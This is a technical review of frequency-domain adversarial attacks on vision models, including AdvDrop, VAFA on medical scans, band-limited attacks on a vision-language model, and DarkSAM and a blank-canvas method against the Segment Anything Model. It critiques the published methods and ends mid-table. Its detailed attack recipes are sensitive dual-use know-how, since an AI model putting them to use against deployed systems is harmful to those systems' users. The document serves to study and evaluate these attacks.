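AdvDrop can erase faint texture, but strong outlines stay in the picture. Suppose the step size is 60. In a faint texture whose columns alternate between 97 and 103, the largest coefficient apart from the average is about 22, which rounds to zero. For a vertical edge from 50 to 200 through the middle of a block, the largest is about 544, which rounds to 540.

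Removing detail doesn't guarantee small changes to individual pixels. On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues measured a maximum change of 0.06 of the brightness scale, or about 15 grey levels, for AdvDrop and 0.03 for PGD. But AdvDrop's overall distortion was much smaller, at 14.95 compared with 54.97 for PGD.

The same rounding can serve as a defence. *Feature Distillation* (2018) proposes applying it an extra time before an image reaches the network. If an attacker has raised a coefficient from 40 to 47, rounding to multiples of 20 brings it back to 40. But a coefficient raised from 48 to 55 becomes 60, whereas the clean value would have become 40. Rounding therefore removes many small additions but enlarges others.

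Duan and colleagues argue that such defences work less well against AdvDrop because further compression can't restore missing detail. With JPEG compression as the defence, AdvDrop succeeded on 82.6% of images and PGD on 70.5%. But AdvDrop used its loosest limit, 100, while PGD was limited to 4 grey levels, so the difference can't be attributed to removing detail alone.

### Building the transform into the budget

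Kouni and colleagues (2026) criticise attacks that insert a hand-picked mask into PGD but keep the pixel limit. The sign-step example shows the kind of mismatch they mean, because the mask and the limit change the perturbation in conflicting ways. Kouni and colleagues replace the pixel limit with one that depends on the transform.

Their transform is a Gabor frame, a collection of wave patterns that each fade out towards the ends of a smooth window. It has more patterns than there are pixels, so the patterns overlap. If $\Psi$ is the matrix that measures how strongly each pattern is present, the permitted perturbations satisfy

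$$\delta^T M \delta \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad M = \Psi^* W \Psi$$

where the diagonal matrix $W$ gives less weight to patterns that overlap heavily with others. The permitted set is an ellipsoid, longer in some directions than in others.

At each step, the attack multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $M$, which favours directions that use little of the budget. If the perturbation leaves the ellipsoid, the projection replaces it with

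$$(I + 2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta$$

where $\lambda$ is just large enough to bring the perturbation back to the surface. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the weight in the attack by Luo and colleagues. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the projection halves a component to which $M$ assigns a cost of 1 and reduces one with a cost of 4 to a fifth. It favours cheap directions without removing any frequency completely. There is no sign step, although the final image still has to fit the brightness scale.

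The table shows how often perturbations computed on one classifier fooled others. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for testing robustness, and Fourier PGD uses a frequency mask. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

| Classifiers | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undefended | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
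| CIFAR-100, undefended | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

These are large differences, but the three attacks did not have the same pixel budget. Kouni and colleagues gave the ellipsoid the same volume as the set of perturbations allowed by the pixel limit, which was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. An ellipsoid with the same volume can still allow larger changes in some directions. In two dimensions, a square that reaches 1 in each direction from its centre has an area of 4. An ellipse with the same area can reach 4 in one direction and 0.32 in the other.

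Doubling the perturbation budget on undefended ImageNet classifiers raised AutoAttack's transfer rate from 33.6% to 44.0%, but raised the Gabor attack's only from 74.5% to 75.4%. The Gabor attack evidently had enough budget at the lower setting, so some of its higher transfer rate may come from larger changes. The comparison also omits attacks designed for transfer, such as spectrum simulation.

Kouni and colleagues attribute the result to the frame's ability to represent patterns by both place and frequency, but their settings give it little resolution in either. Along a row of 224 pixels, the window spans the whole row and has only two frequencies at each position, zero and the highest possible. Running the same attack with other frames under a common limit on pixel changes would show how much the choice of transform contributes.

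## What band-limited attacks show about low and high frequencies

Researchers also use band-limited attacks to test which frequencies a model is vulnerable to. If perturbations worked best at high frequencies, an attack confined to them should do nearly as much damage as unrestricted PGD, and an attack confined to low frequencies should do much less. Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

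### Noise and attacks on classifiers

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive classifiers are to each frequency. They added one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same energy, and recorded the error rate for each. On CIFAR-10, the waves changed colour values by about 32 grey levels (root mean square), far more than a typical attack budget. An ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the classifier much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

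Unlike these waves, PGD perturbations are optimised to fool the classifier. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD on the ordinary classifier, the perturbations had roughly equal energy at every frequency. They look high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose energy is mostly low-frequency. Against the adversarially trained classifier, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency.

Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. The ordinary classifier wasn't robust at any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, so they expected an attacker searching only low frequencies to succeed easily. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already shown that such attacks work.

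Low-frequency attacks might succeed only because they have fewer values to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* by comparing four masks that kept the same number of frequencies, taken from the lowest, the middle, the highest or at random. In one setting, each mask kept 18.3% of the frequencies in a 299×299 image. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images using a momentum version of PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The targets were an undefended classifier, an adversarially trained one, and the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which adds a preprocessing step such as denoising.

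The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks throughout, so the smaller search space doesn't explain its success. It also beat the unrestricted attack against most of the defended classifiers, where the preprocessing steps gave almost no extra protection. It did worse than the unrestricted attack against the undefended classifier.

A band limit only removes options, so the low-frequency attack can do better only if the unrestricted attack missed good perturbations. With full access to the adversarially trained classifier, the low-frequency attack was ahead after one step but not after ten, which supports this explanation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training mainly protects against higher frequencies, possibly because the attacks used in training rarely concentrate on low ones.

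On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. The unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images against an adversarially trained classifier that misclassified 12.9% without an attack. The success rate fell to 46.4% with the lowest quarter of the frequencies and to 37.0% with the lowest sixteenth. Sharma and colleagues attribute this drop to the small size of the images, which are only 32×32 pixels. Even with the lowest sixteenth, the attack added more than half as many errors as the unrestricted attack did.

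### Differences between datasets

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argue that neither low nor high frequencies are generally the weak point. They ran PGD on ResNet-18 classifiers, restricting the attack to one of 64 cosine frequencies at a time. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and its smaller derivative, TinyImageNet.

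On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against ordinary classifiers and low-frequency attacks worked better against adversarially trained ones. This reversal did not occur on the other two datasets, where the gradients were concentrated in the low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. This agrees with the results of Sharma and colleagues, whose low-frequency mask beat the other masks on the undefended classifier too. According to Maiya and colleagues, the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency rests largely on experiments with CIFAR-10.

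They also trained classifiers on images from which they randomly removed 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on CIFAR-10, but by about 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifier could evidently perform almost as well using the remaining frequencies.

To test whether image size explains the difference between datasets, Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, trained new classifiers on them and found similar gradients. This suggests that the content of the images matters as well as their size. However, they compared only average gradients in this test, not the success of attacks.

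*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its training method and architecture as well as its dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations against a classifier biased towards low frequencies were more concentrated in low frequencies. Kapoor and colleagues saw the effect of architecture in segmentation, where ICNet and FCN produced differently shaped spectra on the same street scenes. A result for one classifier therefore can't establish which band is best for attacking SAM.

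### A near tie on a vision-language model

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (February 2026) compared the bands on a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, using 400 multiple-choice questions and a budget of 8/255. After each sign step, the attack filtered the perturbation to the chosen band.

| Measure | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.7900 | 0.8225 | 0.8125 |
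| Share of answers changed | 0.9550 | 0.9475 | 0.9525 |

Of 400 questions, the high-frequency attack succeeded on 329 and the low-frequency one on 316, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The high-frequency attack also succeeded on four more questions than the unrestricted one, although the unrestricted attack could have used the same perturbations. Small differences therefore partly reflect how well each search happened to go.

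The near tie shows that an attacker can fool this model using either low or high frequencies alone, but not that the model is equally sensitive to both. Suppose changing a prediction takes 2 grey levels of low-frequency perturbation or 6 of high-frequency perturbation. With a budget of 8 grey levels, both attacks would succeed, so the test would miss the threefold difference. Repeating it with a budget of 1 or 2 grey levels (1/255 or 2/255) would be more informative.

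In the same experiments, random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whichever frequency band it was in. In a separate test on 100 images from another dataset, ordinary Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% of the same model's answers. The images differed, and the noise strength may have too, but the gap is so large that the answers in the frequency experiments may have been unstable for some other reason. If so, the attacks' high success rates partly reflect that instability.

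Even without this problem, the result would be only indirect evidence about segmentation. The attack has to change one choice among a few answers, whereas an attack on a mask has to change thousands of its pixels in a coordinated way.

### A frequency attack on medical scans

The most detailed experiments with frequency attacks on segmentation outside SAM use three-dimensional medical scans. Such a scan is a stack of slices made up of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, introduced an attack called VAFA, which works in five steps:

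1. Divide the scan into cubes, for example 32 voxels wide.
2. Apply a three-dimensional cosine transform to each cube.
3. Round every coefficient to a multiple of its own step size.
4. Transform the cubes back and reassemble the scan.
5. Adjust the step sizes to make the segmentation worse while keeping the scan similar to the original.

The rounding is similar to AdvDrop's, but each cube has its own table of step sizes. A maximum step size limits the attack, but nothing directly limits how much a voxel may change.

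VAFA can alter any frequency, so it isn't a band-limited attack. Its rounding removes small coefficients, many of them high-frequency, but also shifts large low-frequency ones, for example from 1,009 to 1,000, so the damage can't be attributed to either band.

Hanif and colleagues tested two segmentation networks, UNETR and UNETR++, on Synapse, a set of scans with labels for several organs. Both networks combine convolution with attention. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. For masks of 10 and 6 voxels that share 4, the Dice score is 8/16, or 0.5, while the IoU is 0.33. The table also gives LPIPS, which measures how similar the attacked scan looks to the original, with higher values meaning more similar.

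| Attack | UNETR, Dice | UNETR, similarity | UNETR++, Dice | UNETR++, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – | 84.7 | – |
| PGD, 4 grey levels | 62.7 | 98.9 | 77.5 | 95.7 |
| PGD, 8 grey levels | 50.8 | 95.3 | 67.1 | 85.1 |
| VAFA, maximum step size 20 | 32.2 | 97.5 | 45.3 | 94.2 |
| VAFA, maximum step size 30 | 29.8 | 96.9 | 39.3 | 94.7 |

On both networks, VAFA with the larger step size did more damage than PGD at 8 grey levels and kept the scans more similar to the originals. Random noise of comparable strength barely affected UNETR, leaving its Dice score at 74.2.

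Much of the advantage comes from the size of the cubes. With a maximum step size of 20, cubes 8 voxels wide left UNETR with a Dice score of 56.2, while cubes 32 voxels wide left it with 32.4. Similarity to the original scans fell only from 98.7 to 97.5. Larger cubes include lower frequencies, which may be one reason they work better, but Hanif and colleagues didn't test this by excluding frequencies. Using all three dimensions also seems to help. In another comparison, applying the transform to each slice separately in 8×8 blocks left a Dice score of 61.7, while 8×8×8 cubes left 52.5, though the cubes also changed the scans slightly more.

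VAFA has less of an advantage over PGD on boundary error. The 95% Hausdorff distance is roughly how far apart two boundaries are after ignoring the worst 5% of points. On UNETR, it rose from 14.0 without an attack to 64.5 under PGD at 8 grey levels and 59.9 under VAFA with the larger step size. PGD displaced the boundaries slightly more, even though it left a much higher Dice score. On UNETR++, VAFA displaced them more, with a distance of 85.2 compared with 78.3 under PGD.

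### Training against the frequency attack

Hanif and colleagues then trained new versions of the networks on both clean scans and scans attacked with VAFA. They added a frequency consistency loss, which penalised differences between the cosine transforms of the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a scan. The table gives Dice scores on Synapse, with PGD at 4 grey levels and VAFA at a maximum step size of 20.

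| Network | Training | No attack | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR | Ordinary | 74.3 | 62.7 | 32.2 |
| UNETR | On PGD | 73.5 | 65.5 | 42.5 |
| UNETR | On VAFA | 75.7 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| UNETR++ | Ordinary | 84.7 | 77.5 | 45.3 |
| UNETR++ | On PGD | 75.4 | 67.8 | 38.2 |
| UNETR++ | On VAFA | 82.7 | 70.6 | 78.2 |

Training on VAFA was a strong defence against it. Training on PGD protected UNETR from VAFA much less and made UNETR++ more vulnerable to it, so robustness to pixel attacks doesn't reliably extend to frequency attacks.

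Hanif and colleagues conclude that their training protects against both kinds of attack. The results for UNETR support this, although the gain against PGD is only about 3 points. For UNETR++, both forms of adversarial training lowered robustness to PGD. The ordinary network kept a Dice score of 77.5 under PGD, compared with 70.6 for the network trained on VAFA and 67.8 for the one trained on PGD itself.

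The consistency loss accounted for only a small part of the protection on Synapse. With UNETR, it raised the Dice score under PGD from 64.8 to 65.9 and made almost no difference under VAFA. It helped more with UNETR++ on ACDC (the heart-scan dataset, not the street-scene one), raising the Dice score under PGD from 76.3 to 85.4.

### Band comparisons on volumetric segmentation

A later study, *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing which frequencies matter by manipulating the low, middle and high bands of three-dimensional scans. Its abstract claims high success rates, less computation and better black-box transfer for the attack as a whole, but it gives no overlap scores and doesn't identify the most effective band. It therefore doesn't support choosing high frequencies over low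 ones.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) covers more architectures, comparing convolutional, transformer and Mamba-based networks on four datasets. It also considers SAM-Med3D, a model for medical volumes trained on large segmentation datasets. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, a three-dimensional version of CosPGD, and VAFA, run both with access to the target model and by transfer. This design can show whether VAFA, a frequency attack, beats the pixel attacks on a given network, but it can't show whether low or high frequencies are responsible, because VAFA uses the whole spectrum.

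Evidence from medical volumes therefore supports optimising in the frequency domain more than it supports any particular band.

### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

Comparisons between frequency bands usually set the same pixel limit for every attack, but perturbations within that limit can differ in energy. With a limit of 8 grey levels, a row that alternates between +8 and −8 has an average squared change of 64, while a smooth wave that peaks at 8 has an average of only 32. Flattening the wave's peaks would raise its energy but also add higher frequencies.

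The cutoff also affects the comparison because it sets how many frequencies each band contains. If a circular filter divides the spectrum of a square image halfway to the highest horizontal frequency, the low band contains about 20% of the frequencies and the high band about 80%. When a sign step of 8 grey levels has its energy spread evenly across the spectrum, filtering it leaves a root-mean-square change of 3.5 levels in the low band and 7.2 in the high band. Later steps can reduce this difference, but the high-frequency attack starts with more energy and can produce more patterns. In three dimensions, halving the range in each direction leaves only an eighth of the frequencies in the low band. Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the same number of frequencies in each mask.

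Perturbations with the same pixel limit can also differ in visibility. The limits that Deng and Karam derived from human vision allow the finest diagonal pattern to be about eleven times as strong as one of the coarser ones. Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations at 16/255, whereas Maiya and colleagues found theirs imperceptible on the larger datasets at 4/255. High frequencies may therefore be the better choice for keeping a perturbation hidden, even where low frequencies do more damage at the same pixel limit. That preference would reflect human vision rather than what the model relies on.

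Studies also use "low" and "high" for different frequency ranges. Yin and colleagues' sensitivity map for ImageNet covers waves with up to 31 cycles across the picture. Sharma and colleagues' low band extends to about 64 cycles when the mask keeps 18.3% of frequencies. Every wave in the ImageNet map would therefore fall within that low band, so Yin and colleagues' finding that the model is sensitive to "all but the lowest frequencies" is compatible with the success of low-frequency attacks.

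Whether a frequency counts as low or high also depends on the image's resolution. A wave with 16 cycles across the picture has the highest horizontal frequency that a CIFAR-10 image can hold, but it is near the bottom of the range in SAM's 1024-pixel input, which can hold up to 512 cycles. A photograph 4096 pixels wide can hold up to 2048. If an attacker confines a perturbation to the upper half of the photograph's range, SAM's resizing will either remove it or alias it into lower frequencies before the encoder receives the image.

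## Two frequency-aware attacks on the Segment Anything Model

DarkSAM and the blank-canvas method are two attacks designed for SAM. They have little in common except that both target high frequencies, even though experiments on other models give no general reason to prefer them.

| | DarkSAM | Blank canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make SAM fail on anyone's images | Let the owner of a photograph detect later edits |
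| Perturbation | One for all images | One per image |
| Prompt | Unknown to the attacker | Chosen by whoever checks the photograph |
| Goal | Swap object and background | Give every pixel the same score |
| Budget | 10/255 | 16/255 |
| Use of frequency | A loss on the LL and HH sub-bands | A loss at edges and a mask on the gradient |
| Main target | SAM with its smallest encoder | SAM with its largest encoder |

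### How DarkSAM chooses its target

An attacker who computes a universal perturbation doesn't know which object a user will click on. Zhou and colleagues therefore attack several objects at once. For each training image, DarkSAM

1. draws ten random prompts, either clicks or boxes,
2. runs SAM with these prompts and merges the masks into one,
3. splits the pixels into a foreground, where the scores are positive, and a background, where they are negative,
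4. changes the perturbation to reverse the two, with an extra loss that steers its frequencies,
5. clips the perturbation to the budget.

In one of their photographs, clicks on a can and a spoon give two separate masks, which are merged into one that covers both objects. The attack became stronger as they increased the number of prompts from one to ten, then weaker as they increased it to 100. Zhou and colleagues suspect that too many prompts add redundant information. Another possibility is that 100 random clicks land on nearly everything, including road and sky, so the merged mask leaves hardly any background. However, Zhang and colleagues, who attacked many clicks on a single image, did better with 400 clicks than with 100.

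### Swapping object and background

If $s_i$ is the score at pixel $i$, $F$ the foreground, $B$ the background and $N$ the number of pixels, the loss for the swap is

$$J_{sa} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in F}(s_i + \tau)^2 + \sum_{i \in B}(s_i - \tau)^2\right]$$

The attack minimises this loss, which pulls the foreground towards $-\tau$ and the background towards $+\tau$. Zhou and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.

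In Zhou and colleagues' pseudo-code, the attack assigns pixels to the two groups once, before the first step. In their prose, the split comes from SAM's output on the attacked image. Repeating that split at every step would work against the attack, because a foreground pixel whose output had just dropped below zero would count as background, and the loss would push it back up.

Suppose an object fills a fifth of the picture, with scores of 8 inside it and −10 elsewhere. The loss starts at

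$$0.2 \times 81 + 0.8 \times 121 = 113$$

A complete swap would bring the loss to zero, but a flat map with a score of −1 everywhere already brings it down to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The attack can therefore achieve 97% of the possible reduction without moving any background pixels into the mask.

This may explain why SAM's masks for the attacked images are almost entirely dark, although the loss is meant to produce a bright background. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found little difference between values of $\tau$ from 1 to 1000, and with a target of 1000 a flat map at −1 is far from minimizing the loss.

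A flat map has no contours, while a complete swap leaves the object's outline exactly where it was. Zhou and colleagues report mIoU and show thresholded masks, so we can't tell from their results whether contours survive in the confidence map.

### A frequency loss that does not depend on the image

DarkSAM adds a second loss, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1:

$$J_{fa} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big) - \mu\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\psi(x), \psi(x+\delta)\big)$$

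Here MSE is the mean squared error, $\phi$ rebuilds an image from its LL sub-band alone, $\psi$ rebuilds it from HH alone, and $\mu$ is 0.01. Minimising the loss keeps LL close to the original and changes HH, which Zhou and colleagues treat as texture.

However, the wavelet transform is linear, so $\phi(x+\delta) = \phi(x) + \phi(\delta)$, and the same holds for $\psi$. The image cancels out:

$$J_{fa} = \mathrm{mean}\big(\phi(\delta)^2\big) - \mu\,\mathrm{mean}\big(\psi(\delta)^2\big)$$

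Apart from the effect of clipping at pure black and white, a given perturbation has the same frequency loss on a photograph of gravel as on one of clear sky. The loss favours some frequencies over others, which is reasonable for a universal pattern, but it doesn't account for where an image has texture. The table shows the loss for four simple perturbations of 10 grey levels, using the Haar transform.

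| Perturbation | Change in LL | Change in HH | $J_{fa}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 0 | 100 | −1 |

The stripes score zero because the loss leaves out LH and HL, the sub-bands that hold most of the fine detail of vertical and horizontal edges. DarkSAM can still change that detail, but only the swap loss gives it a reason to. The LL sub-band holds a blurred version of every edge, and the frequency loss discourages changes there. If contours survive because attacks disturb edges too little, this loss is poorly aimed at the problem. (Zhou and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose.)

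Equating HH with texture also leaves out coarser textures. The formulas describe one round of the transform on a 1024×1024-pixel image, so HH mainly holds patterns that repeat every two to four pixels in both directions. Coarser textures fall mostly into LL, which the loss is designed to preserve.

The loss penalizes a change in LL 100 times as strongly as it rewards an equal change in HH. In practice, it is therefore close to the penalty that Luo and colleagues used against classifiers, with a small added reward for changing HH.

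### How much weight the frequency loss has

With the published weights, even the LL penalty is weak. The pseudo-code keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so a budget of 10/255 is about 0.039 and the mean squared change is at most 0.0015. After multiplying by $\lambda$, the frequency loss can vary by less than 0.0002. The swap loss is in squared score units, and in the example above it fell from 113 to 3.2. At the minimum of the combined loss, the swap loss could be at most 0.0002 higher than without the frequency loss, so the frequency loss would do little more than choose between perturbations with nearly equal swap loss.

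The conclusion depends on the units. If the code computes the frequency loss on brightness values from 0 to 255, the loss terms are about 65,000 times larger. The LL penalty can then reach 10, which is enough to matter, and the HH reward can reach 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues report that the frequency loss helps. In tests on ADE20K with click prompts, they removed each of the method's four losses (foreground, background, LL and HH) and write that no variant "can compete with the complete method". They also compared the swap loss with and without the frequency loss on datasets other than the one used to compute the perturbation, and again found an improvement. They don't give the size of either gain in the text.

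A penalty on LL could plausibly help, even though it only discourages some perturbations. Zhou and colleagues compute the pattern on 100 images and test it on others, and a constraint can keep the pattern from fitting those 100 too closely. But to show that high frequencies are responsible, one would have to reverse the loss, so that it preserves HH and changes LL, and compare the two versions at the same budget. The published ablation (a test that removes parts of a method) doesn't include this case.

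### DarkSAM's results

Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations on 100 images from each of four datasets and tested them on 2,000 images from each. The datasets were ADE20K, COCO (everyday photographs), Cityscapes and SA-1B, which is SAM's training set. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack reduced mIoU on two of these datasets when the perturbation and the test images came from the same dataset. The last row gives the mIoU without an attack, which is also the largest possible reduction.

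| Attack | ADE20K, clicks | SA-1B, clicks | ADE20K, boxes | SA-1B, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal attack | 1.62 | 5.28 | 0.28 | 1.76 |
| Universal PGD | 4.85 | 10.04 | 0.97 | 3.11 |
| SegPGD | 4.24 | 8.92 | 0.89 | 3.46 |
| Attack-SAM | 2.91 | 9.54 | 0.51 | 3.12 |
| DarkSAM | 64.96 | 77.07 | 69.72 | 84.22 |
| mIoU without an attack | 65.39 | 77.21 | 74.59 | 89.41 |

The gap is very large, but SegPGD and Attack-SAM normally compute a new perturbation for every image, and Zhou and colleagues converted them into universal attacks for this comparison. When Zhang and colleagues used Attack-SAM as intended, on one image and one known click, it removed about 95% of SAM's own mask. The 9.54 points in the table therefore show how badly it generalises, not that PGD is weak against SAM. SegPGD also needs a correct class for each pixel, which SAM doesn't have, so the conversion must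 have changed its loss.

DarkSAM differs from these attacks in its merged masks, its swap loss and its frequency loss, so the table can't show how much each contributes. The table also has no row for random noise of 10 grey levels, which would show whether the weaker attacks do more than add noise. In a few tests with box prompts, the original universal attack and another older one slightly raised SAM's mIoU. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the perturbed images may resemble SAM's training data. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the same attacks changed the mIoU by less than two points in the other box tests.

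### Transfer to other images, prompts and encoders

DarkSAM lowered mIoU by more than 60 points on average across three models (SAM and two variants, HQ-SAM and PerSAM), click and box prompts, and every pairing of the four datasets. The results varied widely with the dataset used to compute the perturbation, although Zhou and colleagues call its influence minor. With boxes, a perturbation computed on COCO reduced SAM's mIoU to 2.97% on new COCO images, while one computed on SA-1B reduced it to 27.38%. With clicks, a perturbation computed on Cityscapes reduced it to 22.23% on COCO. Zhou and colleagues recommend using SA-1B, but for SAM the results support this only with clicks. With boxes, the COCO perturbation was more effective on three of the four datasets.

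The claim that a single pattern works for "any form of prompt" also needs qualifying. Perturbations computed with boxes usually worked well against clicks, but those computed with clicks were much less reliable against boxes. In the weakest case, Zhou and colleagues computed a perturbation with clicks on Cityscapes and tested it with boxes on COCO, where it lowered SAM's score by only 10.94 points, from about 79 to 68. Computing the perturbation with a mixture of five clicks and five boxes largely solved this problem. On SA-1B, this lowered the score by 76.42 points when tested with clicks and 86.45 with boxes.

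DarkSAM was also less effective against a larger SAM encoder. On SA-1B with click prompts, it removed 77.07 points against the smallest encoder and 48.03 against the medium-sized one. That is still a strong universal attack, but it is far from making SAM segment nothing.

### Revealing edits on a blank canvas

Song and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, use an attack to protect photographs. The procedure is:

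1. The owner computes a perturbation that flattens SAM's confidence map and publishes the perturbed photograph.
2. Someone edits part of it, for example with an AI tool that replaces an object.
3. Anyone who wants to check the photograph runs SAM on it. The new pixels lack the perturbation, so SAM should respond to them and to little else.

According to MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, another protective tool, PhotoGuard, spoils edits by adding a perturbation that makes an AI model edit the photograph as if it were a different target image. The blank-canvas method only makes the edit detectable.

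This setting is much easier for an attacker than DarkSAM's. The owner has SAM's weights, needs to handle only one image, and can agree on a prompt with the person who will check it. Song and colleagues use a single click in the top left corner, although they also write that they choose the prompt at random from the image, which contradicts this. The canvas doesn't have to look blank under any other prompt, so their results don't show that SAM is unable to segment the photograph in general.

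SAM's encoder mixes information from across the image, so an edit in one corner could disturb the flat scores elsewhere. The owner can't prepare for this, because the edit comes later.

Song and colleagues turn the scores into a map of the edit with Otsu's method, which tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that best separates the values into two groups. Suppose most of the scores lie within 1 of the constant and those for an edited face differ from it by 20. Otsu's method puts the threshold between the two groups and so separates the face from the rest of the image. It would also split a photograph without edits into two groups, perhaps marking faint leftover contours as an edit, which is why contours matter so much for this application. The paper's main results cover only edited images, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for unedited ones.

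### The parts of the blank-canvas attack

The basic loss is the squared difference between SAM's scores and a constant $C$. Song and colleagues write that this loss alone leaves high-frequency edges visible, so they add three components.

**An edge loss.** It compares the wavelet coefficients of the original and perturbed images at several levels, but only at places that the Canny edge detector marks as edges:

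$$L_{\text{hfc}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\big(W_k(x+\delta) - W_k(x)\big)\odot M_{\text{edge}}\right\|^2$$

$W_k$ gives the coefficients at level $k$, $M_{\text{edge}}$ is the edge map and $\odot$ multiplies the two location by location. Song and colleagues want this value to be large. Because $W_k$ is linear, the difference in brackets is again $W_k(\delta)$, but here the edge map makes the loss depend on the photograph. Using several levels also lets the loss cover coarser detail than DarkSAM's single HH sub-band.

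The edge loss rewards any change at an edge, including one that makes the edge stronger. With a budget of 16 grey levels, for example, the attack can change a Haar detail value of 40 to 24 or 56, and both changes get the same reward, 16² = 256. The basic loss determines whether either change helps hide the edge from SAM. The edge map is also likely to miss faint textures, since the Canny detector responds to clear changes in brightness.

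A **similarity term** is meant to keep the change inconspicuous. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Song and colleagues apply SSIM to low-frequency versions of the original and perturbed images at several scales.

In spectral optimisation, each step of the attack uses a Fourier mask to remove frequencies below a cut-off from the gradient. The attack then adds momentum, takes a sign step and clips the perturbation to 16/255. Both the sign step and the random starting noise can put removed frequencies back.

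The filter also interferes with the similarity term. That term depends only on low frequencies, so its gradient is mostly low-frequency too. If the cut-off lies above that range, the filter removes most of the gradient before it can affect the perturbation, and the similarity term cannot correct the low frequencies that the sign step brings back. The main text doesn't give the cut-off, so we can't tell how serious this is.

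The size of the steps follows the fixed schedule

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\left(1 - e^{-5t/T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\alpha_0$ at 2 grey levels, the first step has size zero, the step halfway through is about 1.8 levels and the last is almost 2. Attacks more often do the opposite and shorten their steps towards the end. Flattening would seem to need small final corrections, because every score has to approach one particular value.

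### Contradictory signs in the published formulas

The paper combines the components into a stealth loss and states the whole problem as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_p\,\|\mathrm{SAM}(x+\delta, p)\|_1 + \lambda L_{\text{lfc}} - \beta L_{\text{hfc}}$$

where $p$ is a prompt, $L_{\text{lfc}}$ is the similarity, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The pseudo-code also climbs the gradient. But the next formula in the paper describes the part with SAM's scores as "MSE suppression", which only makes sense if the attack reduces it. Neither direction gives every term the effect that the text describes.

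| Term | Intended effect | Maximising | Minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of SAM's scores | Suppress them | Wrong | Right |
| $+\lambda$ × low-frequency similarity | Keep it high | Right | Wrong |
| $-\beta$ × change at edges | Make it large | Wrong | Right |

Replacing the similarity with one minus the similarity and descending the gradient would fix all three. Song and colleagues presumably ran something like this, because maximising the printed formula would drive SAM's scores away from zero and reward leaving the edges unchanged. The code would show what they ran, but someone implementing the method from the formulas alone would have to guess.

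The target constant is also unclear. Song and colleagues set $C$ to 15, saying that background pixels have scores of about this size, but SAM's background scores are negative. They also write that the loss leads to negative values and that SAM finds no mask in a protected image, so a minus sign is probably missing. The formula above contains no constant, and the one labelled "MSE suppression" pulls the scores towards zero.

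A blank canvas can use any constant score, as long as the detection step accounts for it. The published detection rule marks a pixel as edited if the absolute value of its score exceeds the threshold. This works when the canvas is at zero, but if the canvas is at −15 and an edit raises some scores to −3, the rule would mark every pixel except the edited ones.

### How well it locates edits

Song and colleagues tested the method on photographs edited with five AI tools. Their main measure is the F1 score, which compares the detected region with the edited region and is the same as the Dice score for masks. EditGuard, the main competitor, hides a watermark in the photograph before publication. The detectors in the second column look for traces of editing in an unprotected image, and the table gives the best of them for each tool.

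| Editing tool | Best detector without protection | EditGuard | Blank canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
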